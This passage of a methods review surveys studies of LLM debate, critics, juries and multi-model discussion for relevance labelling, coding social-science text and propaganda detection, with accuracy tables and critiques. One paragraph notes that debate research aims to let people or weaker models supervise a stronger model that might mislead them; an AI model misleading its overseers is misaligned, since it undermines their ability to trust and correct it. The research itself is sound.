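The rebuttals made little difference to the judges' verdicts. Qwen3.5-35B scored 0.85 with the original prompt when it saw only the answer and the critic's first message, slightly more than after the full debate. In the three pairings that improved, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the rebuttals on 94% to 99% of items. The rebuttals raised the cost per puzzle from $0.13 to $0.49 with Gemini and from $0.76 to $1.55 with Opus.

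Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the critic classifies answers better than the judge does alone and the judge checks what the critic says. Both conditions held in the three pairings that improved, and neither held in the other two.

The second part failed clearly when gpt-oss-20B was the judge. In one programming problem, the critic correctly warned that the program would fail when the input was zero. The judge replied that the program had a special case for zero, which it didn't, and accepted the program with 99% confidence. Claude Opus reviewed a sample of transcripts to see whether the judge had done its own checking before reaching a correct verdict. gpt-oss-20B had done so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It seems to have summarised the criticism instead of doing its own checking.

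Five pairings are too few to establish the condition, and the researchers call it a hypothesis. Both parts of the condition held or failed together in every pairing, so the results can't separate their effects. In a more direct test of the first part, Elasky and colleagues kept the programming debates the same but replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the critic's own model. The consultancy score rose from 0.69 to 0.81 while the debate score stayed at about 0.84, so the critic's advantage shrank from 14 points to 3.

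### Would the critic's own label do as well?

If the critic has to be the better classifier, a designer could use its label and leave out the judge. The published error rates can be used to compare the critic's labels with the judge's, because the critic recorded whether it agreed with each answer before the speeches began.

| Critic and judge | Critic wrong | Judge wrong after debate |
|---|---|---|
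| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 10.7% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 9.1% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.9% | 19.3% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 20.3% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 23.7% | 22.4% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic's own label was about as accurate as the judge's ruling. The judge got one more puzzle right than the critic with Gemini and three more with Opus, but about 14 fewer programming problems with Qwen. In the other two pairings, the judge was more accurate than the critic, but just as accurate without criticism. None of the five pairings therefore gives good evidence that a critic and a judge together are more accurate than the better of the two alone.

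This doesn't undermine the purpose of Elasky and colleagues' study, which is to test whether people or trusted weaker models can supervise a stronger model that might mislead them. In that situation nobody can simply adopt the critic's label, so it is useful to know that a weaker judge can benefit from most of the critic's skill. Someone labelling survey answers or abstracts usually has no such reason to distrust the stronger model, so they would do better to just ask it for its label.

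A model's performance also depends on its role. Qwen3.5-122B had a macro-F1 of 0.80 as a judge that saw only the answer, while its error rates as a critic imply a macro-F1 of about 0.86. A designer who wants the best single label should therefore try asking a model for a critique before concluding that it needs a partner.

### Arguing only over the images they read differently

In the study by Elasky and colleagues, both speakers were copies of one model. Adhikari and Lapata (2025), in *Debating for Better Reasoning*, used different models and had them debate only the questions they disagreed on. The debaters were four models of about 7 billion parameters that can read images: LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2.5-VL and two versions of Molmo. They answered questions about pictures, charts and diagrams from three benchmarks, and each debater defended only the answer it had given.

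The judge, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, couldn't see images. It read each debater's description of the image and two rounds of argument, then chose an answer. In consultancy, a single model described the image and answered the judge's questions. The table shows accuracy on the disputed questions only, averaged over each model's disputes with the other three.

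| Model | Alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% |

Debate scored 5.5 points higher than the strongest debater on the disputed questions. Pairs disagreed on about 38% of all questions, so the overall gain is roughly two points.

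Little of that gain came from having an opponent. With Qwen2.5-VL as its only adviser, the judge was 59.9% accurate, and adding an opponent raised this by 0.6 points. Most of the improvement over Qwen2.5-VL seems to come from passing its description to a larger model that reasons better. An opponent made a big difference only when the adviser was one of the weaker models, which a designer who knew their scores wouldn't use alone. Adhikari and Lapata didn't test the judge on the two descriptions and answers without the arguments, which would show how much the debate itself contributed.

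They also report that debaters won about as often as they were right, whereas consultants persuaded the judge far more often than they were right. Part of this difference follows from the rules. When two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, one is right and one wins, so their average accuracy and average win rate are both 50%, whatever the judge decides. A consultant has no opponent, so a gullible judge can believe it every time. Still, the more accurate debaters generally won more often, which the rules don't guarantee.

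Debate did worst when the models were very unequal in accuracy, as expected from the threshold for a judge. On the yes-or-no benchmark, Qwen2.5-VL scored 82.9% and Molmo-7B-O scored 70.1%. If they disagreed on 30% of questions, Qwen2.5-VL would have been right in 71% of the disputes, and a judge would have had to be right more often than that to improve on Qwen2.5-VL alone. Both debate and consultancy lowered accuracy for this pair.

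Adhikari and Lapata also used the judge's written reasoning about the disputed questions to train LLaVA-OneVision, without any human labels. On a benchmark left out of the training, the model's average accuracy rose from 63.2% to 67.5% with reasoning from debates, and to 65.0% with reasoning from consultancy.

### Who can learn from a debate

A judge can learn from a debate only if the debaters know something it doesn't and it can recognise that knowledge when they explain it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people and models on the same debates. The debates covered scientific and technical developments that few people know well, such as supersonic passenger aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each question offered a true and a false statement. Two copies of Claude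 Opus 4.5 argued for one statement each, in three turns of up to 100 words, and the judge chose a statement before and after reading the debate.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

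Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B are statistically significant. People started below 50% partly because Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of them to begin with a false belief about the general topic.

In the consultancy group, where one adviser argued for one of the statements, people's accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The title's claim about humans is based on the contrast between this small fall and the rise after debate. Judging by the percentages, 92 people read a debate and 80 consulted an adviser. The two groups finished only nine points apart, which could easily be chance in samples of this size. The debate group had started ten points lower, so it had more room to rise towards the 50% expected from guessing.

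Even after the debate, people were much less accurate than most of the models had been before it. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge doesn't have. These facts were probably in the models' training data, so the debate could teach most of them little, and it could mislead them because one of the two debaters always argued skilfully for a false statement.

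Gemma-3-4B had more to learn than the other models but ended up below chance, like the judges in the study by Elasky and colleagues that couldn't make use of a critic. Carro and colleagues propose that the debaters should be stronger than the judge, but not by too much. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters in strength, and Gemma-3-4B too far below them. They call this explanation tentative. It doesn't fit the people in the study well, since they presumably knew the least relative to the debaters and still gained.

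People did better still when the researchers combined their separate verdicts. The accuracy of a vote weighted by confidence rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. In groups that discussed the question after reading the debate, the discussion did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

Discussion between models again raises the persuasion problem in *SLMJURY*. Carro and colleagues formed panels of three or seven judges and told some members to hold the true general belief about a topic and the others the false one. After reading the debate, the judges discussed it for three rounds. The table shows how often a judge in the minority changed sides.

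| Panel | Correct judge gave way | Wrong judge gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In panels made up of copies of one model, wrong majorities were more persuasive than right ones. In mixed panels, right majorities were more persuasive, clearly with seven judges but not reliably with three. Discussion raised the accuracy of the mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3% and slightly lowered the accuracy of the panels of copies. Laddha and colleagues found no such benefit from mixing models, perhaps because their teams combined good judges with much weaker ones, while these panels used five capable commercial models. The judges in the mixed panels also had different invented personal backgrounds, so the mix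 of models may not explain the whole effect.

Pressure to agree made the results worse. When panels of three copies had to reach a consensus, the share of minority judges who changed sides rose from 25% to 54%, and the discussion lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. *SLMJURY* had its agents keep arguing until they agreed, though it didn't tell them to agree.

These panels are a poor guide to the accuracy a designer could expect, because the researchers had told many of the judges to believe something false. The best panel scored 64.3%, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 92.9% alone, without such an instruction and before reading any debate.

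## Relevance labels: assigned opposing positions and referral to people

The debates described so far were meant to produce a final label, but a debate can also help a designer decide which items to send to a person. Ban, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Completing Missing Annotation*, built a system called DREAM for this purpose. It assigns two copies of a model opposite positions on every item, accepts their label if they agree, and refers the item to people if they don't. DREAM was far more accurate than a single quick answer from the same model, but most of the improvement seems to have come before the copies had read each other's arguments.

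### From assigned positions to a label

The task comes from search engine tests, which score an engine by the relevant passages it finds. Annotators can check only a small share of all passages, so many relevant ones have no label, and an engine that finds them gets no credit for them. Ban and colleagues wanted to fill these gaps in seven test sets. The labeller sees a query, one or more accepted answers and a passage, and decides whether the passage supports at least one of the answers.

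Both agents are copies of Llama-3.3-70B, a 2024 model. The first prompt tells agent A that it has already answered yes and agent B that it has already answered no. Each agent then quotes any evidence from the passage, responds to the other's position, gives a reason of up to 100 words and answers yes or no. Either agent may abandon its assigned position.

Suppose the query is "How long does cooked rice keep in the fridge?" and the accepted answer is "four to six days". The passage reads: "On Friday I fried the rice I had cooked on Monday, and nobody got ill."

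1. In the first round, A answers yes because Monday to Friday is four days. B answers no because one person's experience doesn't show how long rice keeps in general.
2. In the second round, each agent reads both reasons. The instructions state that a specific example can't justify a general claim, so A changes its answer to no.
3. Both agents now answer no, and the passage gets the label "irrelevant" without a person seeing it.

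If the passage had instead read "Cooked rice will last most of the working week", the agents might have disagreed. A could argue that this means four or five days, and B could reply that the instructions rule out answers that the passage only implies. If they still disagreed after the second round, three crowd workers would read the passage and both agents' latest arguments, then vote.

### Accuracy on the items each method kept

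Ban and colleagues tested DREAM on 700 items that experts had labelled, 212 as relevant and 488 as irrelevant. A program that always answered "irrelevant" would be right on 70% of them. Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by averaging the recall for the two categories:

balanced accuracy = (share of relevant items labelled correctly + share of irrelevant items labelled correctly) / 2.

Always giving the same label then scores 50%.

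| Method | Items referred | Recall, irrelevant | Recall, relevant | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Llama, one short answer | 0% | 50.2% | 97.5% | 73.9% |
| Confidence-based referral | 3.5% | 74.5% | 89.6% | 82.1% |
| Confidence-based referral | 25% | 80.2% | 95.3% | 87.8% |
| Confidence-based referral | 50% | 94.1% | 98.4% | 96.3% |
| DREAM | 3.5% | 91.9% | 98.4% | 95.2% |
| Three crowd workers | 100% | 89.9% | 97.8% | 93.8% |

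The scores for the automatic methods cover only the items they didn't refer to people, so a method can raise its score by referring difficult items. The 96.3% is therefore less impressive than it looks, because it applies to half the items, while DREAM's 95.2% applies to nearly all of them. When crowd workers labelled the items that DREAM referred, the whole system scored 95.1%.

To fill the gaps in the seven test sets, DREAM labelled 116,622 items and referred 4,056 of them to people, whose labels cost about $506. Referring half would have left people more than 58,000 items to label.

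DREAM's lead over the crowd workers is too small to be sure of, because with 700 items, chance could move its score by about 1.5 points either way. Its score of 95.2% was also the best result of all the debate settings Ban and colleagues tried, and it fell to 93.7% when they swapped which agent came first.

*LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments* (Takehi, Voorhees and colleagues, 2024) presents the confidence-based method, LARA. It refers to people the items for which a model's two most probable labels are closest in probability. As people label those items, LARA learns to correct the model's probabilities. For example, if only half of the passages to which a model gives a 70% probability of being relevant turn out to be relevant, LARA starts referring items near 70%, because those are the most uncertain.

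At 3.5% referral, LARA had only about 24 human labels to learn from. Takehi and colleagues tested it on collections of 60,000 items or more, where even their smallest budget provided over 100 labels. The comparison is fair for someone with only 700 items to label, but LARA would probably do better on a collection as large as the one DREAM later labelled.

### Where the improvement came from

The single Llama scored so badly partly because of how Ban and colleagues chose the test items. Before the debates, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o-mini screened 296,053 candidate items. The researchers dropped those all three called irrelevant and drew the 700 test items from the rest. The screening used the same short prompt as the single-model baseline, so it had already removed the irrelevant passages that Llama found easiest. If the dropped passages were all irrelevant, a single Llama would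 have been right on about 84% of the irrelevant passages in the full pool, instead of 50%.

The prompts also differed. The single model got three short sentences on how to decide and had to answer without explaining, while the debaters got eight rules about what counts as support and had to quote evidence and give reasons. In Zabaleta and Lin's abstract-screening study, adding criteria to the prompt more than tripled one model's score, so the rules alone might account for much of DREAM's lead. A single Llama given the same eight rules and allowed to reason would have been a better baseline.

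Varying the number of rounds gives some idea of how much the exchange itself contributed. Another copy of Llama settled the remaining disagreements, and the scores cover all 700 items. Balanced accuracy was 90.0% after one round, 93.3% after two and 93.2% after three. In the first round, neither agent has given a reason yet, so each knows only the other's assigned position. The rise from 73.9% to 90.0% must therefore have come from the rules, the reasoning, the assigned positions and the extra copy that settled disagreements. Reading and answering the other agent's argument added about three points.

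There is better evidence that assigned positions help. Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025) used them earlier in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* to check whether summaries were faithful to their source. They had noticed that models often overlook errors in a fluent summary but can find them when told that the summary is wrong. Four copies of Llama-3-70B debated each summary for up to three rounds, and two started from the position that it was unfaithful.

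| Balanced accuracy | Council meetings | Interviews | CNN news | BBC news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote over repeated answers | 69.1% | 61.1% | 62.6% | 68.9% |
| Debate, no assigned positions | 69.1% | 63.1% | 60.3% | 70.2% |
| Debate, assigned positions | 75.1% | 66.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% |

Debate without assigned positions did about as well as the vote. Assigning positions added 3.5 to 6.6 points. The agents found more errors but also raised more false alarms.

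### Disagreement as a sign of difficulty

The other systems in this report start with labels that models produce without an assigned position, then try to resolve any disagreements. DREAM assigns opposing positions on every item, so the initial disagreement gives no information about the item. Only disagreement that remains after the debate counts as a sign that the item is hard.

Because DREAM assigns its two agents opposing positions, one always starts with the right label, even when both would have chosen the wrong one alone. This gives DREAM a chance to catch shared errors, which are never discussed when only disagreements are debated.

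However, the agents give up their assigned positions easily. They agreed on 90% of the 116,622 items after the first round, before either was shown the other's reasons. For those items, agreement means only that Llama gave the same answer whether the prompt nudged it towards yes or no. This is a sensible check on whether a label is stable, but it involves very little debate.

The remaining conflicts do seem to mark harder items. Without the debate record, crowd workers had a balanced accuracy of 87.3% on referred items, compared with 93.8% on the full test. Koupaee and colleagues tested the idea directly on 770 summary sentences, 131 of which linguists had marked as ambiguous. One news summary, for example, referred to "Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit", which leaves unclear whether he had commented on Brexit. Treating a sentence as ambiguous when no agent had changed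 its position after three rounds was a weak test, with a balanced accuracy of 66.1%. Using the variation among 41 repeated answers gave 52.0%, barely better than chance.

Showing crowd workers the debate record raised their balanced accuracy on referred items from 87.3% to 92.0%, and their agreement with one another (Fleiss' kappa) from 0.50 to 0.62. This is somewhat surprising, because *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) cites earlier research in which AI explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether or not it was right. DREAM's record gives people an argument for each side, which may protect against this. But the experts who set the correct labels had also read arguments for both sides, written by a smaller Llama model, so some of the crowd workers' improvement may reflect similar arguments influencing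 both groups.

### How often the agents agreed on a wrong label

To test whether agreement implies correctness, Ban and colleagues took 651 items on which the agents had agreed after one round and had the agents continue to a fifth. The share of wrong labels was 5.0% after the first round, fell to 3.9% after the second, and returned to about 5% from the third onward. DREAM stops as soon as the agents agree, so it misses the second-round improvement.

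The published recall figures imply that the agents agreed on about 40 wrong labels among the 700 test items, while DREAM referred only about 24 items to people. Checking the referred items therefore leaves most of the errors uncorrected. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) calls the rate at which all models agree on the same wrong answer the "shared-error floor", since no measure of agreement can detect these errors.

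Nearly all of the 40 were irrelevant passages that DREAM labelled relevant. Since it labelled about 209 relevant passages correctly, roughly one in six of its "relevant" labels was wrong, which its balanced accuracy of 95.2% obscures. DREAM later added 29,824 passages it had labelled relevant to the seven test sets. At the same error rate, nearly 5,000 of those would be mistakes.

Agreement is less informative when there are only two categories. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) proves a limit on the share of a model's repeated answers that any one wrong option can receive. If the wrong answers are spread evenly over four options, that share is at most a quarter, so any option with a larger share must be correct. With two categories, all the wrong answers fall on one label, so no level of agreement guarantees that a label is right.

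On harder questions, agreement can be a much less reliable sign of correctness than it was for DREAM. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports high self-agreement in 77% of cases on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and 48% of the answers in those cases were wrong.

### Pairing Llama with Qwen

Both agents in DREAM are the same Llama model, so they are likely to share errors. In an appendix, Ban and colleagues tried replacing one or both with Qwen2.5-72B, also from 2024.

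| Starts at "relevant" | Starts at "irrelevant" | Recall, irrelevant | Recall, relevant | Balanced accuracy | Items referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama | 91.9% | 98.4% | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 95.1% | 82.8% | 89.0% | 2.6% |
| Llama | Qwen | 95.8% | 88.7% | 92.3% | 6.6% |
| Qwen | Llama | 96.0% | 91.4% | 93.7% | 6.5% |

Llama tends to accept passages, so it misses few relevant ones but accepts more irrelevant ones than Qwen. Qwen is stricter and rejects about one relevant passage in six. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) also finds that models differ in how much support they require before calling a document relevant, and suggests that the task depends more on setting this threshold than on reasoning.

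In a mixed pair, a passage counts as relevant only if both the lenient model and the strict one accept it. Recall on irrelevant passages was therefore slightly higher than for either model paired with itself. Recall on relevant passages fell between the results for the two self-pairings, well below that of Llama paired with itself. The mixed pair scored 1.4 points higher when each model started from the position it was less inclined to take, but that difference could be due to chance.

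Ban and colleagues conclude that mixing models helps only when all of them are strong, because Qwen's weaker performance lowered the pair's score. This fits the results for *SLMJURY*, where adding weaker models also hurt. But they tested only one combination of model families, and their conclusion depends partly on how they scored the pairs. Balanced accuracy gives each relevant passage more than twice the weight of an irrelevant one, because there are fewer relevant passages. If we count every item equally and assume that referral left the proportion of relevant passages unchanged, the two Llamas score about 93.9%, the mixed pairs about 93.6% and 94.6%, and the two Qwens about 91.4%.

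By that count the mixed pairs were as accurate as the two Llamas, but they referred nearly twice as many items to people. The extra referrals did little to reduce the number of wrong labels that both agents accepted, which was about 41 for the two Llamas and about 42 and 35 for the mixed pairs. The two model families seem to share many of their errors, as with Kohli's nine models.

Mixing Llama and Qwen models made little difference in teams of four, where all four had to agree. Four Llamas had a balanced accuracy of 94.3% and referred 11.2% of items to people, while two Llamas and two Qwens had a balanced accuracy of 94.7% and referred 13.0%.

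### A vote with as many calls

Ban and colleagues don't compare DREAM with an ensemble that makes the same number of calls. Its 95.2% therefore shows that the whole system works much better than one short answer, but not that debate works better than voting. That comparison matters because debate among three different models did slightly worse than a vote when Ferreira and colleagues gave both methods equal compute.

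DREAM makes two calls for most items and four for the rest, an average of about 2.2. It costs seven times as much as the single short answer because its prompts and responses are also longer. A fair comparison would be with a vote over three independent answers, each produced with DREAM's eight rules and room to reason, or over seven short answers. The vote would need some randomness in the sampling, because Ban and colleagues ran Llama with none, and at that setting it would nearly always give the same answer.

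*JudgeBlender* (Rahmani et al., 2024) describes two ways to get that variety for relevance labels. One is to give a single model several different prompts, and the other is to use several models. Both combine the resulting labels by averaging or voting. Referral would be simple to add, because items with split votes could be sent to a person, just as items with unresolved debates are.

The voters could start from assigned positions without reading each other's reasons, as in DREAM's first round. Comparing that vote with the full debate, at the same rate of referral, would show whether the arguments are worth paying for. At the prices Ban and colleagues report, three such calls on each of the 700 items would cost less than a dollar in total.

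## Coding text for social research: when the correct label is itself disputed

To score a vote or a debate, researchers need a correct label for every item. In social research, that label often comes from two people who disagreed at first and then talked until they agreed. A model's "accuracy" is then the share of items on which its label matches theirs. Debates between models have rarely improved on a single model by this measure, but experts can use disagreements between models to find where their instructions are unclear.

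### How people code text

In deductive coding, social scientists label text with categories fixed in advance. A codebook defines the categories and usually gives examples of each. *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains* (Borchers, Tajik and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure, which is much like that for screening abstracts, except that the coders often rewrite the codebook as they discuss their disagreements.

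Suppose a student says "I timesed both sides by three" and the tutor replies "So you multiplied both sides by three." One coder might label the reply as repeating the student's words, and another as rephrasing them in mathematical language. Both descriptions fit, so the coders need a rule, such as counting any change of vocabulary as rephrasing. They could equally have chosen the opposite rule, which would change the correct label.

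In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), two education experts coded mathematics tutoring in this way, using a codebook of 29 tutoring moves plus "None". Their initial labels differed on 336 of the first 825 utterances (41%). In each of those cases, at most one expert's initial label could match the label they finally agreed on, so the experts' initial labels matched the final ones at most 80% of the time on average.

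The final labels are uncertain in other ways too. The experts didn't revisit agreed labels, even after changing the codebook, so an early label may conflict with a later rule. In the main test set, 6.1% of utterances had more than one agreed label, and He and colleagues counted only the first as correct.

### Simulating the experts' discussion

He and colleagues first tested whether a model could reproduce the experts' discussions. For each of the 336 disputed utterances, two copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, started from the two experts' labels and argued for up to ten rounds. In one version, each copy also had a persona based on the expert's PhD thesis. The debates matched the experts' consensus in 47.6% of cases with personas and 52.1% without.

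Choosing between the experts' two labels at random would have matched their consensus 50% of the time if they always settled on one of the two, and less often if they sometimes chose a third. The debates did slightly better than this comparison suggests, because He and colleagues counted unresolved debates as wrong. Of the 298 debates without personas that ended in agreement, 59% matched the consensus.

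In a second test, the agents didn't have the experts' labels. GPT-4o coded all 825 utterances once with each persona, scoring 40.2% and 41.3%. The two versions then debated the 110 utterances they had labelled differently. We can work out from the published percentages how the original labels compared with the experts' consensus.

| Labels from the two personas | Utterances |
|---|---|
| Same label, right | 317 |
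| Same label, wrong | 398 |
| Different labels, better persona right | 24 |
| Different labels, other persona right | 15 |
| Different labels, both wrong | 71 |

Debate produced the correct label for 24 of the 110 disputed utterances (21.8%), the same number that the better persona had labelled correctly alone, so overall accuracy stayed at 41.3%. Choosing the correct label whenever either persona had proposed it would have raised accuracy only to 43.2%, because both labels were wrong in most of the disputes. The 398 shared errors, which the agents never discussed, were a much bigger problem.

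Changing the persona added little variety to the labels. When He and colleagues compared four models, one model's labels under different personas agreed with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.68 to 0.90. Different models with the same persona agreed less, at about 0.48 to 0.64.

### Using disagreement to rewrite the codebook

He and colleagues therefore stopped trying to simulate the experts and used disagreement between different models to decide what to ask the experts themselves. The experts' answers changed the instructions for every item, whereas DREAM refers single items to people.

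Six models from different developers coded 6,595 new utterances with the experts' first codebook: GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 Coder, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 3. The disagreement on an utterance is the entropy of the models' votes, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

D = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ n,

where p is the share of votes for each label and n is the number of models. With six models, D is 0 if they all agree and 1 if they all give different labels. A five-to-one split gives 0.25, an even split between two labels gives 0.39, and an even split between three gives 0.61.

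Each label's score is then the average of D over the utterances where any model chose it, weighted by the number of models that did. "Revoicing" had the highest score, 0.64, followed by "Restating" at 0.60. The label for telling a student that an answer is correct had the lowest, 0.19.

The researchers tried three ways of using the experts' time. The experts edited codebook changes proposed by GPT-5.6 Sol, answered the model's questions about unclear boundaries, or labelled 60 contested utterances each and explained their choices. In the last two cases, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the codebook using the experts' answers or their labels and explanations. The six models applied each revised codebook to 4,032 other utterances. The table shows the results for the best version of each method, and its last column covers the ten labels with the most disagreement.

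| Codebook | Time per expert | Accuracy | F1 on most disputed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' first version | – | 53.4% | 0.295 |
| Revised by GPT-5.6 Sol alone | none | 53.1% | 0.323 |
| Model's revisions, edited by experts | 0.9 hours | 53.7% | 0.346 |
| Revised from experts' answers | 3.0 hours | 60.5% | 0.526 |
| Revised from experts' labels and reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9% | 0.568 |
| Experts' own version after six months | about 300 hours | 57.8% | 0.429 |

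GPT-5.6 Sol could find unclear boundaries without help, but it could not determine which side the experts would choose. Their labels and reasons supplied this information, and the resulting codebook worked better for models than the one the experts had written.

We cannot conclude that three hours of work can replace the roughly 300 hours spent on the whole project, because the experts had finished the project before they began the shorter tasks. They had already labelled the test utterances and settled many of the difficult boundaries. They also did the labelling task last, after two other rounds of thinking about the codebook.

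The study doesn't show how much choosing contested cases contributed either. To find out, the experts could label and explain 120 randomly chosen utterances, and GPT-5.6 Sol could revise the codebook from those. The accuracies are also averages over eight ways of combining the six models' labels, including majority voting and Dawid–Skene. Without each model's own score, we can't tell whether the best model alone would have done as well with the new codebook.

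### Copies of one model in discussion

Borchers and colleagues tested discussion on a similar task with a more settled codebook. They had six open models code 579 segments of algebra tutoring for eight features, such as greetings, instructions and encouragement. In each discussion, two copies of one model coded the segment and criticised each other's codes. If they still disagreed, a third copy decided. The table shows how often the yes-or-no decisions matched the human ones.

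| Model | One agent | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 85.5% | 81.6% |
| OpenHermes V2 7B | 85.8% | 84.9% |
| WizardLM 2 7B | 87.2% | 85.6% |
| Phi-3 14B | 89.6% | 89.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 89.7% | 89.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 89.9% | 90.0% |

Borchers and colleagues also compared a single agent with discussion between agents for each combination of model, feature, persona and temperature (the amount of randomness in the answers). Of 432 comparisons, 70 showed a statistically significant difference. The single agent did better in 65 of these and discussion in five. All five used OpenHermes to code the feature "Guiding Feedback".

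These percentages make all the models look more capable than they were. Most features were rare. Based on the published frequencies, a model that always answered "absent" would have matched the human coders on about 92% of decisions, which is higher than any score in the table.

OpenHermes's discussions also contained little argument. In a sample of 900 turns, chosen from cases where discussion had corrected a label, the agents gave a reason in only about 80, although their instructions required one. Some agents discussed text that wasn't in the segment. One referred to the tutor asking what a factor is, when the segment was just "We found them".

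Borchers and colleagues used copies of one model in every discussion, so they leave open the question of how different models would do. They suggest that discussion may help more when the codebook is less clear.

### Long arguments and accurate codes

Kim and Mitchell (2026), in *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, report that more intense disagreement was associated with higher accuracy. They used two copies of GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model, on classroom dialogue, human-rights cases, interview answers about music and medical abstracts. Each copy labelled one code at a time as "present", "absent" or "undecidable" in a passage. The copies discussed their conflicts for up to three rounds and wrote a new rule whenever they reached agreement. Both then coded everything again with the discussions and new rules in their prompts.

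This second coding was more accurate for codes whose discussions had been longer and had ended in agreement less often. It was also more accurate for codes where a smaller share of the conflicts had ended in the correct label. Kim and Mitchell conclude that arguing over borderline cases clarifies what a code covers, even if the coders don't settle those cases correctly.

The same pattern could arise if debate had no such effect. Suppose the coders disagree about only 10 of 500 passages for a clearly defined code. All 10 are borderline, so the arguments are long and only two end correctly. For a vague code, they disagree about 100 of the 500 and quickly settle 60 of those correctly. If all the other labels are right, accuracy is 98.4% for the clear code and 92% for the vague one. The clear code has higher accuracy because most of its passages were easy, even though its arguments were longer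 and fewer ended correctly.

Other details of the study support this explanation. If discussion were repairing the initial conflicts, we would expect codes with more of them to improve more, but they didn't. The coders also wrote new rules only after reaching agreement, so an unresolved argument could help only through the transcript in the prompt.

Codes that started with more "undecidable" labels improved more. This may be because "undecidable" presumably can't match a human label of "present" or "absent", which leaves those passages more room for improvement.

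A proper test would vary the discussions while keeping the passages the same. For example, Kim and Mitchell could randomize the number of rounds or repeat the second coding without the transcripts. They also recommend having agents take opposing positions on ambiguous material, but they did not vary the style of discussion. Koupaee and colleagues' experiment with assigned positions is better evidence for that advice.

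### Several models and two people on propaganda

Sharma, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Council of LLMs*, did use different models. The task was to decide whether a sentence used a propaganda technique, such as loaded language or name-calling. Three models each labelled 200 sentences from news articles and 200 from journalists' posts on X. Each model then read all three labels and justifications, with the models' names removed, and labelled the sentences again. The researchers tested three OpenAI models and then three open ones. The table shows F1 scores averaged over the two categories.

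| Model | News, alone | News, after reading | Posts, alone | Posts, after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| o3 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B, distilled) | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

The weakest model in each group improved and the others got worse. In both groups and on both kinds of text, the best model alone beat all three models after reading. The gaps are only one to four points, and with 200 sentences any one of them could be chance, but all four favour the best model alone.

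Sharma and colleagues blame the weaker annotators for misleading the stronger ones. A shared bias probably contributed too, since most of the models labelled text as propaganda too often. Working alone, GPT-4o wrongly flagged 45% of the harmless news sentences, and this rose to 57% after it read the other models' justifications.

The best result, 0.84, came from GPT-4o when it read two human annotators' labels for the posts instead of the models' labels. The other five models also did better with human labels than alone. But the reference labels seem to come from the same two annotators and a third person who settled their differences. Where the two agreed, a model could usually match the reference label by copying theirs. The study doesn't report what copying alone would have scored, so we can't tell how much GPT-4o added.

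Sharma and colleagues also tried combining one person with GPT-4.1, with GPT-4o making the final decision. They report a score of 0.79, slightly above that of GPT-4o alone, but the precision and recall they give for the two categories imply a score of about 0.75, slightly below that of GPT-4o alone.

Some of the models' "errors" were reasonable readings. One model labelled "What could possibly go wrong at Norwich?" as propaganda because it casts doubt on the place. The human label was "not propaganda", but Sharma and colleagues consider the model's reading defensible. They are less convinced by a case where a model found loaded language in an invitation to complete a poll because the website's name, Freedom Outpost, contained "freedom".

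*Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection* (2025) found that annotators worked faster and agreed more when a model had already marked and labelled the suspicious phrases. Higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean better labels, though, since all the annotators saw the same suggestions.

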